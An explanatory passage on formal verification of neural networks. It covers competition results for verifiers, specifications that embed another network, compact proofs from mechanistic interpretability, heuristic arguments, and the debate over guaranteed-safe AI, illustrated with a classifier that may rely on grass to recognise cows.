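A verifier is a complicated program and can make mistakes. Of the 13 programs in the competition, eight received penalties on the main track for wrong results or for claiming a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one penalty, NeuralSAT had 94, and a third program had 955. The third program's developer attributes its penalties partly to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

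A claimed proof is harder to check than a claimed counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The researchers who set these questions had removed most pictures with known counterexamples. They warn that the set may therefore fail to expose false proofs, so ACT's perfect score doesn't show whether its proofs were correct.

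In another set of questions, researchers addressed this weakness by planting counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches. These calibrate verifiers just as planted spurious properties calibrate other checkers.

A subtler problem is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the result of each calculation. A proof with a tiny margin may therefore not hold when the network runs on a computer. Ladner and colleagues specified the software and tolerance for checking counterexamples, so borderline verdicts are repeatable, but they acknowledge that another implementation might give different ones.

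Vibecheck's developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, to write the program over two months. It came second and settled 3,108 questions without a penalty, which is good evidence that AI can reduce the work verification takes. A developer who doesn't trust the AI can still check the counterexamples herself. To trust the proofs, she would want the verifier to write out each step so that a much simpler program could check it. Ladner and colleagues make this a longer-term goal for the competition.

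### Writing down the essential property

In principle, a verifier could prove that a model relies on E alone, meaning that any two inputs with the same E get the same output. The developer would then not need a list of spurious properties.

But she would have to give the verifier a mathematical definition of E. Xie and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a car that must brake for stop signs. The definition would have to specify, in pixels, every position, shape, angle and colour a stop sign can have in a picture. Anyone who had such a definition could program it directly and wouldn't need machine learning.

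The developer would also have to define which inputs count as pictures. Most combinations of pixel values look like static and have no correct animal label. If she lets the verifier search all of them, it may report two images of static as a counterexample.

The aircraft networks avoid much of this difficulty because their inputs are meaningful quantities, such as the distance in feet to the other aircraft. Even there, Katz and colleagues proved that the networks meet particular requirements, such as what to advise when the other aircraft is far away. These requirements do not completely define good advice.

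A developer of an image classifier can also settle for partial requirements. She might prove that the classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel gets slightly brighter, since this never changes which animal is in the picture. Such a proof is stronger than a test with edited pictures, but both cover only the kinds of changes she thought of.

### A network inside the specification

Xie and colleagues propose a way around the missing definition. A specification is the mathematical statement that a proof establishes, and they let it include another neural network. For the car, they would train a specification network g to detect stop signs and then prove, for every picture x, that

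if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "brake".

A verifier can handle this because g is also a formula made of weights and ReLUs. But the proof then depends on what g has learned. Suppose g is meant to detect cows but detects grass, and the specification requires a classifier to answer "cow" whenever g does.

| Picture | g detects a cow | Classifier A, which uses the animal | Classifier B, which uses the background |
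|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on sand | No | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Yes | Camel | Cow |
| Camel on sand | No | Camel | Camel |

Classifier A labels every picture correctly but violates the specification on the camel on grass, while classifier B mislabels half the pictures but satisfies the specification. The verifier would correctly refute A and prove B, so a developer who took g as a definition of "cow" would choose the wrong classifier.

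Using one network to check another is circular, even with a proof in between. Xie and colleagues recognise that the two networks may share errors, so they recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture and settings. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that a different architecture may not help much, and different data would help only if the spurious correlation were absent or much weaker in them.

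Experiments by Xie and colleagues show that existing verifiers can handle such specifications, at least for very small networks. In one set, they reduced photographs of traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels and used classifiers with three hidden layers of 12 neurons. For all 50 combinations of sign and training run, the verifier proved that whenever the specification network detected the sign, the classifier identified it too. They attribute this success to the low resolution. On handwritten digits, the same kind of requirement failed in every case except one, where the verifier ran out of time. A requirement of this form holds trivially if the specification network never detects anything, so a developer should check for that before relying on a proof.

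Xie and colleagues also use a network to define which inputs the specification covers. An autoencoder compresses a picture and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the picture is unlike those the autoencoder was trained on. The specification can then exclude pictures with a large reconstruction error. This is meant to avoid counterexamples that would never occur in practice, which makes sense for pictures of static. But an autoencoder trained on cows in pastures may also reconstruct a cow on a beach badly. The specification would then exclude the pictures most likely to reveal that the classifier relies on grass.

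The proof for the slanted digits in the competition relies on a similar assumption. An image generator produces the slanted versions, and the proof covers every picture it can produce within a chosen range. If the generator doesn't reproduce real slanted handwriting well, the proof doesn't guarantee how the model will behave on real slanted digits.

### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

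The proofs described so far treat a network as a large formula. If researchers understand how a network works, they may be able to prove more with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task for which E is easy to define. A network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest.

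The 151 small transformers trained on the task had an average accuracy of 99.92%. A computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. This brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and quickly becomes impractical as the lists get longer.

To find a shorter proof, they worked out what the networks do. A network gives each number in the list a weight, called attention, and mostly copies the numbers with the most attention into its answer. The order of the list hardly matters. On average, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so if a list contains 51, 50 and two much smaller numbers, 51 gets about 77% of the attention.

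Because of this structure, a proof can focus on simple lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the worst possible order and uses the results for these lists to derive a guarantee for more varied ones. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power. The table compares this proof with others, averaged over all 151 networks.

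| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) |
| Check simple lists | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| Same length, with a cruder bound on what the explanation leaves out | 0.0003% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

Checking simple lists takes about four million times less computation than running every list, and it loses fewer than five percentage points. The last proof guarantees a correct answer for only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists, although the networks are almost always right.

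A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee here. Each proof first shows that a calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type, then applies that calculation to a particular network's weights. If the explanation is wrong, the calculation returns a low number. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a test of explanations that come from elsewhere, and considers both the tightness of the bound and the amount of computation the proof requires. A developer could even use an explanation from a neural network she didn't trust, which removes one source of circularity.

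The guarantee also covers spurious properties that nobody has listed. The order of the numbers is one such property, since it shouldn't affect which number is largest. Suppose a network that finds the largest number has a guaranteed accuracy of 95.31%, and someone shuffles a randomly chosen list. The shuffled list is equally random and has the same largest number, so the network's two answers can differ only if at least one is wrong. Each is wrong at most 4.69% of the time, so they differ at most about 9.4% of the time. The same bound holds for any other change that preserves the largest number and leaves the lists equally likely.

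This requires a definition of the right answer and a known distribution of inputs, and nobody has either for photographs of cows. The networks are also tiny, with a single layer, and Gross and colleagues identify an obstacle to proofs about larger ones. An explanation always leaves out some parts of a network that look like noise. A proof must hold in every case, so it has to allow for these parts combining in the worst possible way, and the resulting error can grow quickly from one component to the next.

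### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might accept heuristic guarantees instead of proofs. A heuristic argument uses the structure people have found in a network to estimate how it behaves, and treats the remaining parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when new information appears.

Suppose an explanation of the cow classifier predicts a score of 0.6 for a cow, but leaves out ten small contributions, each between −0.1 and 0.1. These could total −1, and a proof must cover that case, so it can't establish that the score is positive. If the ten contributions are independent and evenly spread over their range, their total has a standard deviation of only about 0.18. A total below −0.6 would then be more than three standard deviations from zero, so one could argue heuristically that the classifier almost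 never misses such a cow.

Now suppose that all ten contributions respond to the same faint trace of the picture's resolution, so that they rise and fall together, and that their total is evenly spread between −1 and 1. The score is then negative for 20% of the pictures. An unknown spurious property can thus make the argument fail by creating a connection that the argument assumes is absent. The estimate is still useful, especially where a proof gives no meaningful bound, but the developer has to look for shared causes with the same imperfect methods as before.

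### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want formal guarantees to become a requirement for powerful AI systems. They argue that above certain thresholds of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety, because critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards and AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They also think research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible without making the systems uncompetitive.

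A safety guarantee has to cover more than a network's output. Proving that a car's network outputs "brake" doesn't prove that the car will stop in time. Proving that the car will stop would require a mathematical model of the brakes, the road and the camera, and a definition of acceptable behaviour. If the model or the definition were wrong, the proof might not protect anyone.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes a different approach for some tasks. His group took a network that had learned to add, automatically extracted its method as ordinary program code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The code could then replace the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example but thinks it suggests the approach isn't impossible. He would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative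 safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

Unlike addition, most of the things people worry about have no simple mathematical definition. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he says, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates mostly dismiss them.

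Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Some proposals would need proofs about biology, which he considers far beyond the state of the art because scientists still don't know what much of human DNA and RNA does. He welcomes the use of AI to write formally verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who built only such tools would fall behind those who built generally capable systems.

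Proponents reply that the slow adoption of formal methods is some evidence of difficulty, but over the next decade they expect much more powerful adversaries, which would make guarantees more valuable, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, which would make guarantees easier to obtain. Progress in verifiers since 2017, particularly Vibecheck, somewhat supports the second expectation.

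Dickson's objection, though, is mainly about the world model and the data, and better mathematics doesn't supply either of these or a definition of "cow". An AI system might propose a definition, but the developer would have to check whether it included the grass around the cow. The case for guarantees is therefore strongest for software, where people can often state precisely what a program should do, and weakest for systems that recognise things in photographs.
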